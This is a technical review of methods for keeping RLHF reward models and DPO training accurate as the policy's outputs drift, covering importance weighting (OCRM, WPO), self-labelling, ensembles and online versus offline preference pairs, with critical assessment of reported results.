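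In an appendix, the researchers explain the exponent as roughly taking the geometric mean of the per-token ratios, since their chat responses were 106 tokens long. But a geometric mean would require an exponent of 1/106, or about 0.009, for one response, and about 0.005 for the tokens of both responses together. The exponent they used is five to nine times smaller.

They also tried larger exponents in single two-stage runs without relative weighting. The win rate was 74.3% at 0.001, 70.0% at 0.003, 74.3% at 0.01 and 72.2% at 0.03, compared with 64.4% for PPO. At 0.03, a log-ratio of 100 nats gives a weight of 20, so the correction was no longer negligible. These results look like noise around a constant gain, whereas a thirtyfold change in the exponent should produce some trend if the weights caused the improvement.

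OCRM changes several things besides the weights, and a separate single-seed experiment with Pythia 1B tested two of them:

| Method | Win rate | Gold score |
|---|---:|---:|
| PPO | 59.6% | −8.62 |
| PPO with the value network and optimiser reset | 60.0% | −8.41 |
| PPO with the KL reference moved | 67.5% | −7.71 |
| OCRM, two stages | 68.6% | −7.56 |
| OCRM, three stages | 71.7% | −7.28 |

Moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model produced 7.9 of the 12.1 points gained by the three-stage method. The paper doesn't say how many stages that run had. Retraining the reward model added 1.1 points if the run had two stages and 4.2 if it had three. In the main experiment, the standard deviation between seeds for the same method was about 2 to 3 points, so even the 4.2-point gain is uncertain.

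Moving the reference at each stage measures KL divergence from a new starting point, which weakens the overall penalty. Ackermann and colleagues tested whether a smaller KL coefficient would have the same effect. It improved PPO, but not to the level of OCRM. They note that ProRL, a concurrent method, moves the reference in the same way. They move it because the retrained reward model should be more accurate near the current policy. With nearly equal weights, there is little reason to expect that, and moving the reference helped even with the original reward model.

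Retraining might also help because a second reward model could make different accidental mistakes, even if it is fitted to almost the same labels. The policy would then lose whatever it had gained by exploiting the first model's mistakes. This explanation fits the results, but nobody has shown that it happened here.

In theory, more frequent retraining should help because it keeps the weights closer to the current policy, but it made the results worse. Stages of 100,000 samples beat shorter ones, both in final score and in score at a given KL divergence. The researchers suspect this is because the newly reset value network is inaccurate early in each stage. That is plausible, since its errors were high for roughly the first 20,000 samples.

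A simple control would settle much of this by following every step of OCRM with $\eta$ set to 0, so that the reward model retrains on equally weighted labels. Ackermann and colleagues don't report this control. Until someone runs it with several seeds, their language experiments are good evidence for the whole procedure but weak evidence that reweighting improved the reward model.

### Weights without the source policy's probabilities

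A year earlier, *WPO* (Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) had proposed weights for DPO that don't require the source policy. The derivation of weighted preference optimisation (WPO) starts from an imaginary procedure in which the current policy writes two responses to a prompt. If that exact pair is in the labelled dataset, the developer keeps it with its label, and otherwise discards it. Over infinitely many repetitions, the developer keeps each labelled pair in proportion to $\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$, so WPO multiplies the pair's DPO loss by that product. Training treats the weight as a constant in each update, so the policy can't reduce its loss just by making the labelled responses less likely.

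The raw product is unusable for long text. A 100-token response in which every token has a probability of 0.5 has a total probability of about $10^{-30}$. WPO therefore uses the geometric mean over tokens, which is 0.5 in this case. It then adjusts for how confident the policy is at each point:

$$w(x,y) = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{m}\frac{p_t}{q_t}\right)^{1/m}$$

Here $m$ is the number of tokens in the response, and $p_t$ is the probability the policy gives to token $t$. The denominator $q_t$ is the average probability of a token sampled from the policy at that point, which equals the sum of the squared probabilities of all possible tokens. If the policy is split evenly between two tokens, $p_t$ and $q_t$ are both 0.5, so either token contributes a factor of 1. If the split is 90 to 10, the unlikely token contributes a factor of 0.12. Outputs typical of the policy therefore get weights near 1,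 even on prompts where the policy spreads its probability over many tokens.

Zhou and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback, a public dataset with AI-generated labels on responses from many models, including GPT-4. On AlpacaEval 2.0, WPO raised the length-adjusted win rate from DPO's 20.6% to 24.4% with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, and from 28.2% to 33.8% with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, averaged over five seeds. Without the adjustment for confidence, WPO reached 22.0% with Mistral. Zhou and colleagues say WPO doesn't fully close the gap with training on the policy's own outputs.

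Ackermann and colleagues object that WPO's weights aren't importance weights, because they aren't divided by the source policy's probability. The labelled pairs already favour responses the source policy tended to write, and WPO doesn't correct that bias. If each type in the summary example is treated as a single response and weighted by its full probability, lists make up 5% of the weighted responses, compared with 2% in the data and 50% under the current policy. WPO's weights are correct only if the source policy was equally likely to write every response.

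The objection is sound if the aim is to estimate the loss on everything the current policy writes. WPO's imaginary procedure covers less than that, because it discards any output that isn't already in the dataset. Ackermann and colleagues accept that WPO may be reasonable when the source policy is unknown, as it is for much public data. In their experiments, WPO did better than DPO in three of six comparisons, including 47.0% against 43.7% for Pythia 1B summaries, and worse in the other three, although they write that it consistently improved on DPO.

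One of Zhou and colleagues' tests also suggests that matching the current policy isn't the whole reason WPO works. Weighting pairs only by the probability of the rejected response worked about as well as full WPO, although a correction for covariate shift should need the probabilities of both responses. Using only the preferred response's probability was usually worse than plain DPO. A more likely explanation is that DPO learns little from lowering the probability of a response the policy would never write. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) describes WPO as a way to approximate on-policy learning from offline speech preferences.

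### Exact ratios in direct preference optimisation

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, put the full probability ratio back into DPO to repair its indirect KL penalty. For small policy changes, the DPO loss splits into a part that favours preferred responses and a part that penalises the squared difference between the two log-ratios. If the pairs come from the current policy, the second part pushes the policy in the same direction as a KL penalty. If they come from the source policy, the match holds only near the start of training, and later the penalty can push probability towards responses that no label covers. Multiplying by the importance weight restores the match.

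Nguyen and colleagues cap the weight to control the variance. The best cap in their summarisation tests was about 2.7, far below the weight of 625 in the summary example. With a weak KL coefficient, DPO and most of its variants peaked after training on 30% to 40% of the data and then declined, while the weighted version maintained its performance and its KL divergence levelled off at about 30 nats. On Anthropic's dialogue data, GPT-4 preferred the weighted version's answers to the dataset's chosen responses 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.1% for DPO.

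The average ratio on the training pairs fell during training, so the updates shrank until the policy barely changed. Nguyen and colleagues describe this slowdown as an automatic form of early stopping. As in the summary example, an average weight well below 1 is also a warning sign that the policy has moved to outputs the labels don't include. The weights usefully kept the policy from training further on labels that no longer fitted, but they provided no information about its new outputs. The method also assumes that the reference model wrote the labelled responses. Other models wrote the responses in the dialogue data and UltraFeedback, so the ratios in those experiments weren't true importance weights.

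*Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same ratio in supervised training before reinforcement learning, to weight demonstrations written by another model. It reports strong results with its simplest version, which multiplies the ratios of all the tokens in a response, as in the derivation above. Demonstrations contain no preferences, though, so these results don't show whether reweighting improves a reward model.

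### Weighting by age

Weighting labels by age is much simpler, but it solves a different problem. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes et al., 2025) considers what happens when people's preferences change, so that the choice probability in the derivation no longer cancels. Its method, non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO), multiplies the loss on a label from time $t$ by $\gamma^{T-t-1}$, where $T$ is the present and $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a label from the latest step has a weight of 1, and one from 50 steps earlier has 0.08.

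Son and colleagues tested this by simulating changes of opinion. In one experiment, one reward model labelled the older UltraFeedback pairs and another labelled the recent ones. When the two reward models disagreed on most pairs and the switch came late, NS-DPO predicted current preferences up to about 20 percentage points more accurately than DPO. When preferences hadn't changed, the two methods performed equally well. In another experiment, answers to survey questions gradually shifted from American opinions to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO was more than 60% accurate, compared with about 55% for the methods that ignored time.

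None of this corrects for changes in a model's outputs. The theory behind NS-DPO assumes good coverage, meaning that the reference policy's responses already vary in every feature that matters. In the summary example, the four list-to-list pairs are the old labels most relevant to the current policy, but age weighting would discount them as heavily as the 4,900 comparisons between plain summaries. A label collected yesterday on an outdated model's responses would get almost full weight.

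When every batch comes from the latest model, newer labels tend to be more relevant, so a developer could use a label's age as a rough substitute for the probability ratio. But age would be a poor substitute after a restart from the SFT model, because the policy initially writes the kinds of response that the oldest labels cover.

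## Adapting the reward model without new human labels

Reweighting changes how much each old label counts, but the reward model still trains only on old responses. Sampling new responses from the current policy takes little compute, so several research groups have tried to adapt reward models to them without asking people to compare them.

Unlabelled responses show what the policy now writes but not what people think of it. In the paragraph-counting example, a sample would show that most answers now have three paragraphs, but not whether people like long answers. Each method therefore needs an assumption about how the old judgements apply to the new outputs.

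### Treating the most common answer as the best

Lang and colleagues call their method Reward Learning on Policy (RLP). They first ran ordinary RLHF on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, with preference labels for 10,000 instructions. They then sampled ten responses per prompt from the trained policy, retrained the reward model using these samples, and trained the policy again.

One version of RLP generates its own preference labels. A small language model groups the policy's ten responses to a prompt by meaning. If the largest group contains at least five, its highest-scoring response becomes the preferred one, and a random response from outside the group becomes the rejected one. This assumes that the policy's most frequent answer is the best, which is reasonable when a question has one right answer. The method labeled a prompt asking for synonyms of "tenacious" but skipped one asking for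 a description of the life of Charles II, because the ten responses had little in common. Skipping open-ended prompts avoids many bad labels, but the reward model then learns nothing new where taste matters most. And if fine-tuning has taught the policy to give the same false answer eight times out of ten, the method marks that answer as preferred.

The invented labels matched a simulated annotator's choices 59% of the time, compared with 56% when the old reward model ranked two responses. If the mistakes are random, a label that is right 59% of the time carries about 3% as much information as a perfect one in a close comparison. Human judges preferred the final policy's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 57.4% of the time, compared with 55.1% for ordinary PPO. With 805 test instructions, each win rate has a margin of error of about 3 points. The invented labels also favoured longer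 responses, which averaged 510 characters against 449 for the rejected ones, so length may explain some of the gain.

The other version generates no labels. It treats two responses to the same prompt as two views of the same content, and trains the reward model's internal representation to keep what they share and discard the rest, while still fitting the human labels. This assumes that the differences between the responses are superficial, which is an odd assumption for a reward model, since its job is to tell such responses apart. The assumption is false whenever one response is right and the other is wrong. This version reached 56.5% with human judges.

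### Spreading out the scores

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *MetaRM*, noticed that as reinforcement learning goes on, a reward model gives increasingly similar scores to different responses to the same prompt. (The AAAI conference published a later version as *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning* (2025).) Their method tries to restore the differences. For $k$ responses $s_1,\dots,s_k$ from the current policy, it measures how far apart the scores are:

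$$\mathcal{J}(\phi) = \frac{2}{k^2}\sum_{i<j}\sigma\big(|r_\phi(x,s_i)-r_\phi(x,s_j)|\big)$$

Each update first takes a trial step that increases this spread, then works out how to fit the old human labels from there, and applies that correction to the original parameters:

$$\phi' = \phi + \eta\,\nabla\mathcal{J}(\phi), \qquad \phi \leftarrow \phi - \alpha\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\phi')$$

Here $\eta$ and $\alpha$ are step sizes and $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual loss on labelled pairs. The update trains the reward model so that it would still fit the old labels after its scores for new responses had moved apart. Dou and colleagues argue that this makes the model learn more from the old pairs that also help to separate new responses.

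The spread depends on the absolute differences between scores, so it stays the same even if every pair is ranked in the wrong order. In the paragraph-counting example, weights of 0.35 and −0.35 spread the scores equally, and the new outputs give no reason to change the sign. The method works only if the qualities that separated good responses from bad ones among the old outputs also do so among the new ones. It also assumes that the new responses differ in quality. Fine-tuning often makes a policy's outputs less varied, and in that case similar scores may be correct.

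The researchers tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, repeating reward-model and policy training for several rounds with the same human labels. People compared each round's policy with the SFT model, and preferred the new policy's response this often:

| Task | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmlessness | 48% | 63% | 72% | 68% | |
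| Helpfulness | 44% | 65% | 69% | 65% | |
| Reddit summaries | 54% | 57% | 63% | 77% | 69% |

Many of the other comparisons were ties. People also preferred the method's summaries to those of ordinary PPO by 54% to 27%, and its helpful answers by 67% to 5%. This evidence is stronger than most work on the subject offers because it comes from human judges. But Dou and colleagues used the best round for each task in the comparison with PPO, which favors their method, and repeated rounds give the policy more training regardless of what the reward model has learned.

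### Making old and new outputs look alike

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) borrows an idea from research on transferring classifiers between kinds of data. Its method, DIAL, uses labelled pairs from a source domain and unlabelled text from a target domain. A "critic" network estimates the Wasserstein distance between the reward model's internal representations of the two domains, which is the smallest average distance the points in one set would have to move to match the other. The reward model learns to fit the source labels while the language model inside it learns to reduce this distance.

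If the reward model's score changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance, their theorem bounds its error on the target:

$$\epsilon_{\mathrm{target}} \leq \epsilon_{\mathrm{source}} + \frac{K}{2}\,W_1$$

$W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, and $\epsilon$ is the average probability the reward model gives to the wrong response. The theorem assumes that one true reward function applies to both domains and that similar pairs should be judged similarly. The second assumption fails when one wrong digit spoils an otherwise identical answer.

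The paragraph-counting example shows how much this approach depends on luck. The later policy writes three paragraphs as often as the source policy wrote one, and vice versa. The only way to make the two policies' outputs indistinguishable without ignoring length altogether is to represent one and three paragraphs identically. This would repair the reward model in the example, because people dislike both lengths equally. If people always preferred longer answers, it would be a serious mistake, but the unlabelled outputs would be the same, so only the few old labels on three-paragraph answers would provide evidence against it.

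Wu and Choudhury measured DIAL's accuracy against existing labels in the target domain, but did not test it on a policy that changes during training. When they translated English Reddit answers into Korean, Thai and Chinese, DIAL raised accuracy from 62.1% to 66.1%. Translation suits the method because an answer that was better in English is nearly always still better in Korean. In a harder test, the task itself changed, from short arguments to full student essays. There, DIAL raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.52 to 0.58, less than a fifth of the way to the 0.86 reached by a reward model trained on labelled essays.

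### Learning from the reward model's own scores

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* introduces R2M, which gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, the numbers the policy computes while generating a response. An attention module combines them with the reward model's own representation of the response. After each policy update, R2M treats the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to a prompt as a labelled pair and trains only the attention module and the final scoring layer. An extra loss term widens the gaps between scores.

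The researchers assume that hidden states carry information about human preferences, because they found that responses with the same preference label had more similar hidden states than responses with different labels. However, the hidden states are only an input, and the training labels are the reward model's own rankings. If the reward model overrates apologies, it ranks an apologetic response above the other response in its pair, and training on that ranking increases the error.

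With Llama-3-8B and the reinforcement learning algorithm RLOO, R2M raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 28.4% to 34.5%. Retraining the scoring layer on its own rankings, without hidden states, reached 31.0%. Replacing the hidden states with random noise gave 25.4%, so the hidden states contributed something. An AI judge decided these win rates. The reward model's accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs also rose from 72.3% to 78.6%, but those labels are AI-generated too.

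Wang, Wu and colleagues retested R2M with other reward models and judges in *The Flip Side of RLHF* (May 2026) and found smaller gains, from 51.7% to 52.0% with one policy and from 16.3% to 17.5% with another. Their own method, SAVE, also relies on the reward model's scores but is more selective about its training examples. An added component predicts the average score of the current policy's responses to each prompt. SAVE labels responses that score well above this average as good and those well below it as bad, and sets aside the ones in between, especially early in training. The reward model then learns to score the two groups further apart, and the policy trains on the updated scores.

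The table gives average accuracy on six reward-model benchmarks, for two policies of 3 and 4 billion parameters:

| Reward model | With Qwen2.5-3B | With Qwen3-4B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| More training on fixed preference pairs | 76.4% | 76.4% |
| Trained on its own highest- and lowest-scoring responses | 76.0% | 76.1% |
| SAVE with a frozen policy | 76.4% | 76.5% |
| SAVE | 76.7% | 77.3% |

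Pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring responses gained almost nothing. Wang, Wu and colleagues explain that the two are sometimes equally good, and training then forces a gap between them based on style. SAVE did better, but it beat further training on fixed pairs by only 0.3 or 0.9 points. The benchmarks also use fixed responses, so they don't measure whether the reward model became more accurate on the policy's latest outputs. Training a new policy against the improved reward model raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 51.7% to 54.2%, with GPT-4.1 mini as judge. The researchers acknowledge that human studies would be stronger evidence.

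Their theory also shows the weakness of self-training. They prove that, under certain conditions, ordinary policy training leads to responses that are hard for the reward model and therefore useful to learn from. One condition is that the reward model's errors grow as the policy changes. But self-training uses the same reward model to decide which of these responses are good, so it relies on the model's judgements where they are becoming less reliable. It can improve the reward model where those judgements are mostly right, but it can't correct mistakes the model makes with confidence.

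### AI judges as substitute annotators

An AI judge can label every new output without relying on the reward model, and researchers have used such judges to label fresh pairs throughout DPO training. But a judge is also a language model that learned its standards from human writing and, usually, from human preferences about earlier models' outputs. It may judge new responses much better than an old reward model does, because it is larger and was trained on more text, but it can still apply an outdated standard to them. Wang, Wu and colleagues argue that a reward model trained on a judge's labels can be no better than the judge. This limit holds for mistakes the judge makes consistently, but it is too strict for random mistakes, which average out over many labels.

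A judge can pick the better response without identifying what makes it better. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' written reasons with human critiques of the same responses. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a flawed reason for 26% of its correct verdicts, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for 34%. Both models date from 2025, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did the matching, including for its own reasons. Lucky guesses are common when there are only two options. If a judge spots the decisive difference in 59% of pairs and guesses at random on the rest, 79% of its verdicts are correct, close to Gemini's measured 82%, and about a quarter of those correct verdicts are luck. A judge that relies on cues such as clear structure may do well on familiar responses but badly once a policy has learned to produce those cues.

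The same researchers ran into the labelling problem again when they trained their own judges. They built a second model, the scorer, to rate the judge's critiques, but it became steadily less accurate as the judge changed during reinforcement learning. Updating the scorer at every step kept it accurate without new human work. For each pair of responses with a stored human critique, the current judge wrote a new critique, another language model checked whether it made the same main points as the human one, and the scorer trained on the result.

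In this case, old human data does fit new outputs, because a human's written reasons can be used to check any later critique of the same pair of responses. These reasons would not help with new responses, which no human has critiqued.

### Borrowing a reward model

Many developers now skip collecting labels and train against someone else's published reward model. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one such recipe from Amazon, for a model with 106 billion parameters. The last stage used a public 8-billion-parameter reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, and about 76,000 prompts from Anthropic's early preference dataset. The researchers ignored the human choices in that dataset during training, and the reward model, rather than people, scored all the new responses.

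This stage raised the win rate on Arena-Hard v2, a benchmark of difficult open-ended requests, from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge. The official model built from the same base still scored higher on creative writing, at 60.3%. Chang and colleagues had not tried a reward model tuned for style.

Their failed attempts show where the reused human judgements stopped working. With HelpSteer3's more varied prompts, reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. The reward model also couldn't reliably score requests with complicated constraints or tasks involving tools. The researchers therefore left these prompts out, and ran this stage last to give the policy less time to exploit the reward model. This assumes that the reward model's training data covers the remaining prompts and a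 much newer policy's responses to them. Stable scores on other benchmarks suggest that training did no broad damage, but they don't test that assumption.

### Avoiding poorly covered outputs

Leaving out difficult prompts is a crude way to keep a policy where its reward model is reliable. An uncertainty penalty does this for individual responses. The developer trains several reward models, called an ensemble, and subtracts a multiple of their disagreement from their average score:

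$$r_{\mathrm{pen}}(x,y) = \bar r(x,y) - \lambda\, s(x,y)$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average, $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. This penalty depends on how firmly the labels determine a response's score, whereas the KL penalty depends on how unusual the response is for the reference policy. A stricter option is to use the lowest score.

Even a plain average of the reward models' scores reduces how much the top-scoring response is overrated. In the earlier example of 16 equally good responses, that response was overrated by 0.88 on average. With four reward models whose errors are independent, this falls to 0.44. If the models share half of their error variance, it falls only to 0.70, and adding more models cannot bring it below 0.62. Reward models trained on the same labels from the same starting model are likely to share many errors,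 and where they all make the same mistake, the penalty for disagreement is zero.

In Wolf and colleagues' simulation, using the lowest score among the reward models from all rounds worked nearly as well as keeping all the labels, at least with the larger models. But each reward model was trained on a different round of labels, so the ensemble contained information about new outputs. A developer with one old dataset can't expect the same benefit.

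The penalty can also prevent improvements. In the A/B/C example, bulleted lists score 0.52 and make up half of the optimal policy's output. Suppose the reward models' scores differ by 0.5 on a typical list, because few labels compare one list with another, and don't differ on other responses. With $\lambda = 1$, the penalised score for lists is 0.02, and they fall to less than 1% of the output even though people prefer them. The policy then rarely produces the responses that would be most useful to show to annotators.

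## Fresh and old pairs in direct preference optimisation

DPO has no separate reward model to adapt or average. It trains the policy directly on the labelled pairs, so an experimenter can keep the loss and the labeller the same and change only where the responses come from. A fresh pair is two responses that the current policy has just generated. An old pair comes from a fixed dataset and may have been generated by an earlier version of the policy or by other models.

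### Where the probability goes

The DPO loss on a pair depends only on its margin, which is the preferred response's log-ratio to the reference policy minus the rejected one's. The margin can grow even when both responses become less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls by a larger proportion. The lost probability then goes to responses outside the pair.

Suppose that in the A/B/C example, the only labels compare short summaries (A) with paragraphs (B), and paragraphs always win. Two very different policies can fit these labels equally well:

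| Policy | A | B | C (lists) | Margin | KL from reference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reference | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 nats |
| First | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.02 | 1.61 | 0.30 nats |
| Second | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.79 | 1.61 | 2.65 nats |

The second policy mostly writes lists, which no annotator has compared with anything. Training can shift a language model toward such responses because the model computes every response's probability from the same parameters. If two responses share most of their wording, making the rejected one less likely tends to make the preferred one less likely too.

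Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, observed this in a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, where DPO lowered the probability of both the preferred and the rejected responses throughout training. With Mistral-7B and the UltraFeedback dataset, however, the preferred responses became more likely. They suggest that a larger model can tell the two responses in a pair apart more easily, especially when the responses come from models of different ability, such as GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. In a small artificial problem, training also made the preferred responses more likely when there were few prompts and less likely when there were many.

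The shift of probability to unlabelled responses can be helpful. Song and colleagues simulated 100 possible responses described by 16 shared features, with labels on only 50 of them. DPO made the labelled winners less likely, but it made the best response, which was unlabelled, more likely. In a second test with 500 responses that had no features in common, DPO still moved probability to unlabelled responses, but the labels gave no information about which of those were good.

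Such a shift would show up quickly in fresh pairs. If the second policy in the table generated the next batch, 96% of the pairs would contain at least one list.

### Fresh responses without labels

Hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), the method Song and colleagues developed from their coverage theory, uses fresh responses but needs no judgements about them. At each step it calculates the DPO loss on a batch of old pairs. The current policy then writes its own responses to prompts from the dataset, and the method uses these to estimate the KL divergence from the reference policy. The update minimises the sum:

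$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{HyPO}}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the table above, the two policies fit the labels equally well, but the first incurs a smaller penalty.

The improvement in Reddit summaries described earlier came from training a 2.8-billion-parameter model with HyPO. For a 1.4-billion-parameter model, HyPO raised the win rate from DPO's 42.2% to 46.4% and reduced the divergence from 45 to 27 nats. These figures are averages over three seeds, and the win rate for a single method varied by about 2.5 points between seeds.

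Song and colleagues also trained the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 26.0% before training, 28.4% after DPO and 30.7% after HyPO. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of 10, DPO lowered the score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. HyPO's summaries were still worse than PPO's, perhaps because a separate reward model generalises better.

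### Fresh pairs labelled by an old standard

At Google DeepMind, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested fresh pairs in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They used IPO, which is closely related to DPO but pushes each margin towards a fixed target instead of always rewarding a larger one. They used an 11-billion-parameter "golden" model in place of human annotators to relabel four public datasets, covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat.

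The offline version trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on those labelled pairs. The online version first trained a preference model of the same size on the same pairs. At each step, the policy generated fresh pairs, the preference model labelled them, and the same loss updated the policy. Both versions therefore started from the same labels, and the golden model never labelled the fresh pairs.

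On all four datasets, online training did better than offline training at the same KL divergence and reached a higher peak. The difference was larger for summaries and helpfulness than for the other two. The researchers tried several settings for the offline version and only one for the online version, so poor tuning of the offline runs probably doesn't explain the difference.

They then tested whether the online run did better simply because it covered a wider range of responses. They saved all the pairs from an online run and trained a new policy on them. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduced the online run almost exactly. Training on them in random order gave little improvement over the old dataset, except on general chat, where the result came close to online training. Shuffling didn't change the coverage, so for the other tasks it also mattered that the policy trained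 on each pair while it was still producing similar responses.

Better responses didn't close the gap either. Offline training barely improved on the starting model when both responses in every pair came from the final online policy and the golden model labelled them. Pairing responses from a fifth of the way through the online run with responses from its end, to increase the contrast, didn't help much. Offline training worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting policy. This suggests that DPO-style training works best with comparisons near the policy's current behaviour, even if the responses are mediocre.

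The offline policy was better at telling good responses from bad ones in the old pairs, ranking 60% to 70% of them correctly when used as a classifier. The online policy ranked fewer than half correctly but wrote better responses. Among offline runs, accuracy on old pairs had little relation to the quality of the policy's responses. A developer who stops DPO training when this accuracy peaks may therefore choose the wrong checkpoint.

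When the researchers trained the policy only to imitate the winner of each pair, without contrasting it with the loser, online training still did better on most tasks, but the shuffled pairs worked about as well as the online run. Seeing pairs at the wrong time may therefore do harm mainly when the loss lowers the probability of rejected responses. Online training's advantage shrank slowly as policies grew to 11 billion parameters, but it did not disappear. The shuffled pairs also worked much better for larger policies on two of the three tasks tested.

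Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, replaced the preference model with a prompted language model, which judged new pairs as the policy trained. In human evaluations on several tasks, this method beat both RLHF and the offline versions of DPO and similar methods, which is stronger evidence of real improvement than a simulated win rate. But the prompted model also supplies new information throughout training, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of newer responses as cleanly as the DeepMind comparison, which used a fixed set of judgements.

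### When freshness matters, and how much

Tajwar and colleagues suggest that fresh pairs help most when the starting policy rarely generates the best responses. They tested this with artificial rewards based on response length. In one task, the shortest response was best, so the policy had to move far from its usual outputs. In another, the best length was the dataset average, which the policy already produced often. For on-policy DPO, the policy generated several responses to each prompt, a reward model trained on the old labels ranked them, and the highest- and lowest-ranked responses formed a pair.

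On-policy DPO learned faster than ordinary DPO and ended with a better policy when short responses were best. It also did better when the researchers shortened 95% of the labelled responses, so that the dataset no longer resembled the starting policy's outputs. When average length was best, all the methods did about equally well. Length is unusually easy to improve in small steps, since a policy that writes slightly shorter responses can soon sample even shorter ones.

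The same researchers varied the age of the samples by having the policy write a large batch and then splitting it across several updates. With 64 responses per update and a batch of 256, the last group is three updates old when the policy trains on it. Even this delay slowed PPO's progress in the shortest-response task, but it made little difference in the task where average length was best. PPO did about as well with eight passes over each batch as with one. It limits how much a sample can change the policy once the policy has moved away from the version that wrote the sample, and methods without that protection got worse with heavy reuse.

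Tang and colleagues also found that shuffling the saved online pairs slightly had no clear effect, and that performance fell only when the shuffling was extensive. *Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) measured tolerance to out-of-date samples in a system that generates responses and trains at the same time, so its training samples are always slightly old. Online DPO tolerated old samples better than the other methods tested, and larger policies tolerated them better than smaller ones.

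These delays are far shorter than those in human labelling. A policy may go through thousands of updates before a weekly batch of labels arrives, so the fact that training can tolerate samples a few updates old is weak evidence that it can tolerate labels collected last month.

### When other models' pairs work better

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*, found that fresh pairs can be much worse than old ones. They trained five models with DPO for two rounds. In each round the pairs came either from the policy itself or from UltraFeedback, whose responses come from many other models. PairRM, a small model that compares two responses, labelled both kinds. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0:

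| Source of the pairs | Llama-3 8B | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 2.7B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before DPO | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| Other models | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 7.2% | 1.3% |
| Policy | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% | 4.9% | 1.0% |
| Other models, then other models | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% | 9.3% | 2.5% |
| Other models, then policy | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% | 7.7% | 2.0% |
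| Policy, then other models | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% | 7.1% | 2.8% |
| Policy, then policy | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% | 5.8% | 2.2% |

In the first round, Llama-3 gained three times as much from its own pairs as from other models' pairs. Zephyr, which had received only supervised fine-tuning, gained less than half as much from its own pairs as from other models'. But after one round on other models' pairs, from UltraFeedback, Zephyr gained 12.5 points from a round on its own pairs, compared with 3.0 from a second round on UltraFeedback.

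Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing training into two stages. In the first, which they call preference injection, the policy rarely generates a good response, so comparisons between its own outputs give little information about what a good one looks like. Varied responses from other models supply that information. In the second, preference fine-tuning, the policy already generates reasonable responses and benefits more from comparisons between high-quality ones, which it can now produce itself.

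They tested the account on Zephyr with a third set of pairs, written by Llama-3. These responses were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied. In the first round, the Llama-3 pairs raised the win rate by 5.4 points, about as much as Zephyr's own pairs (5.6) and much less than UltraFeedback (12.7). In the second round, after UltraFeedback, they raised it by 8.6 points, two-thirds of the gain from Zephyr's own pairs. Much of the apparent benefit of freshness may therefore come from response quality. The remaining third could come from Zephyr's pairs matching the policy better, although the two sets also differed in other ways.

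To identify a policy's stage, Sun and colleagues take two of its responses to a prompt and two from the old dataset, and have the preference model judge all four cross-comparisons. If the old responses win most of these comparisons across the dataset, the developer trains on the old pairs. Otherwise, the developer trains on the policy's own. Llama-3's responses won 62% of the comparisons before DPO, Zephyr's 40% and Phi-2's 23%. (The paper's formula for this score has the two sides reversed, but its algorithm and results imply this reading.)

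The rule picked the better source in 14 of the 15 cases in the table. It failed for Zephyr after a round of training on its own pairs, when Zephyr's responses won 58% of comparisons but UltraFeedback helped more. Adjusting for length lowered Zephyr's win rate to 46%, and with that figure the rule would have picked the better source.

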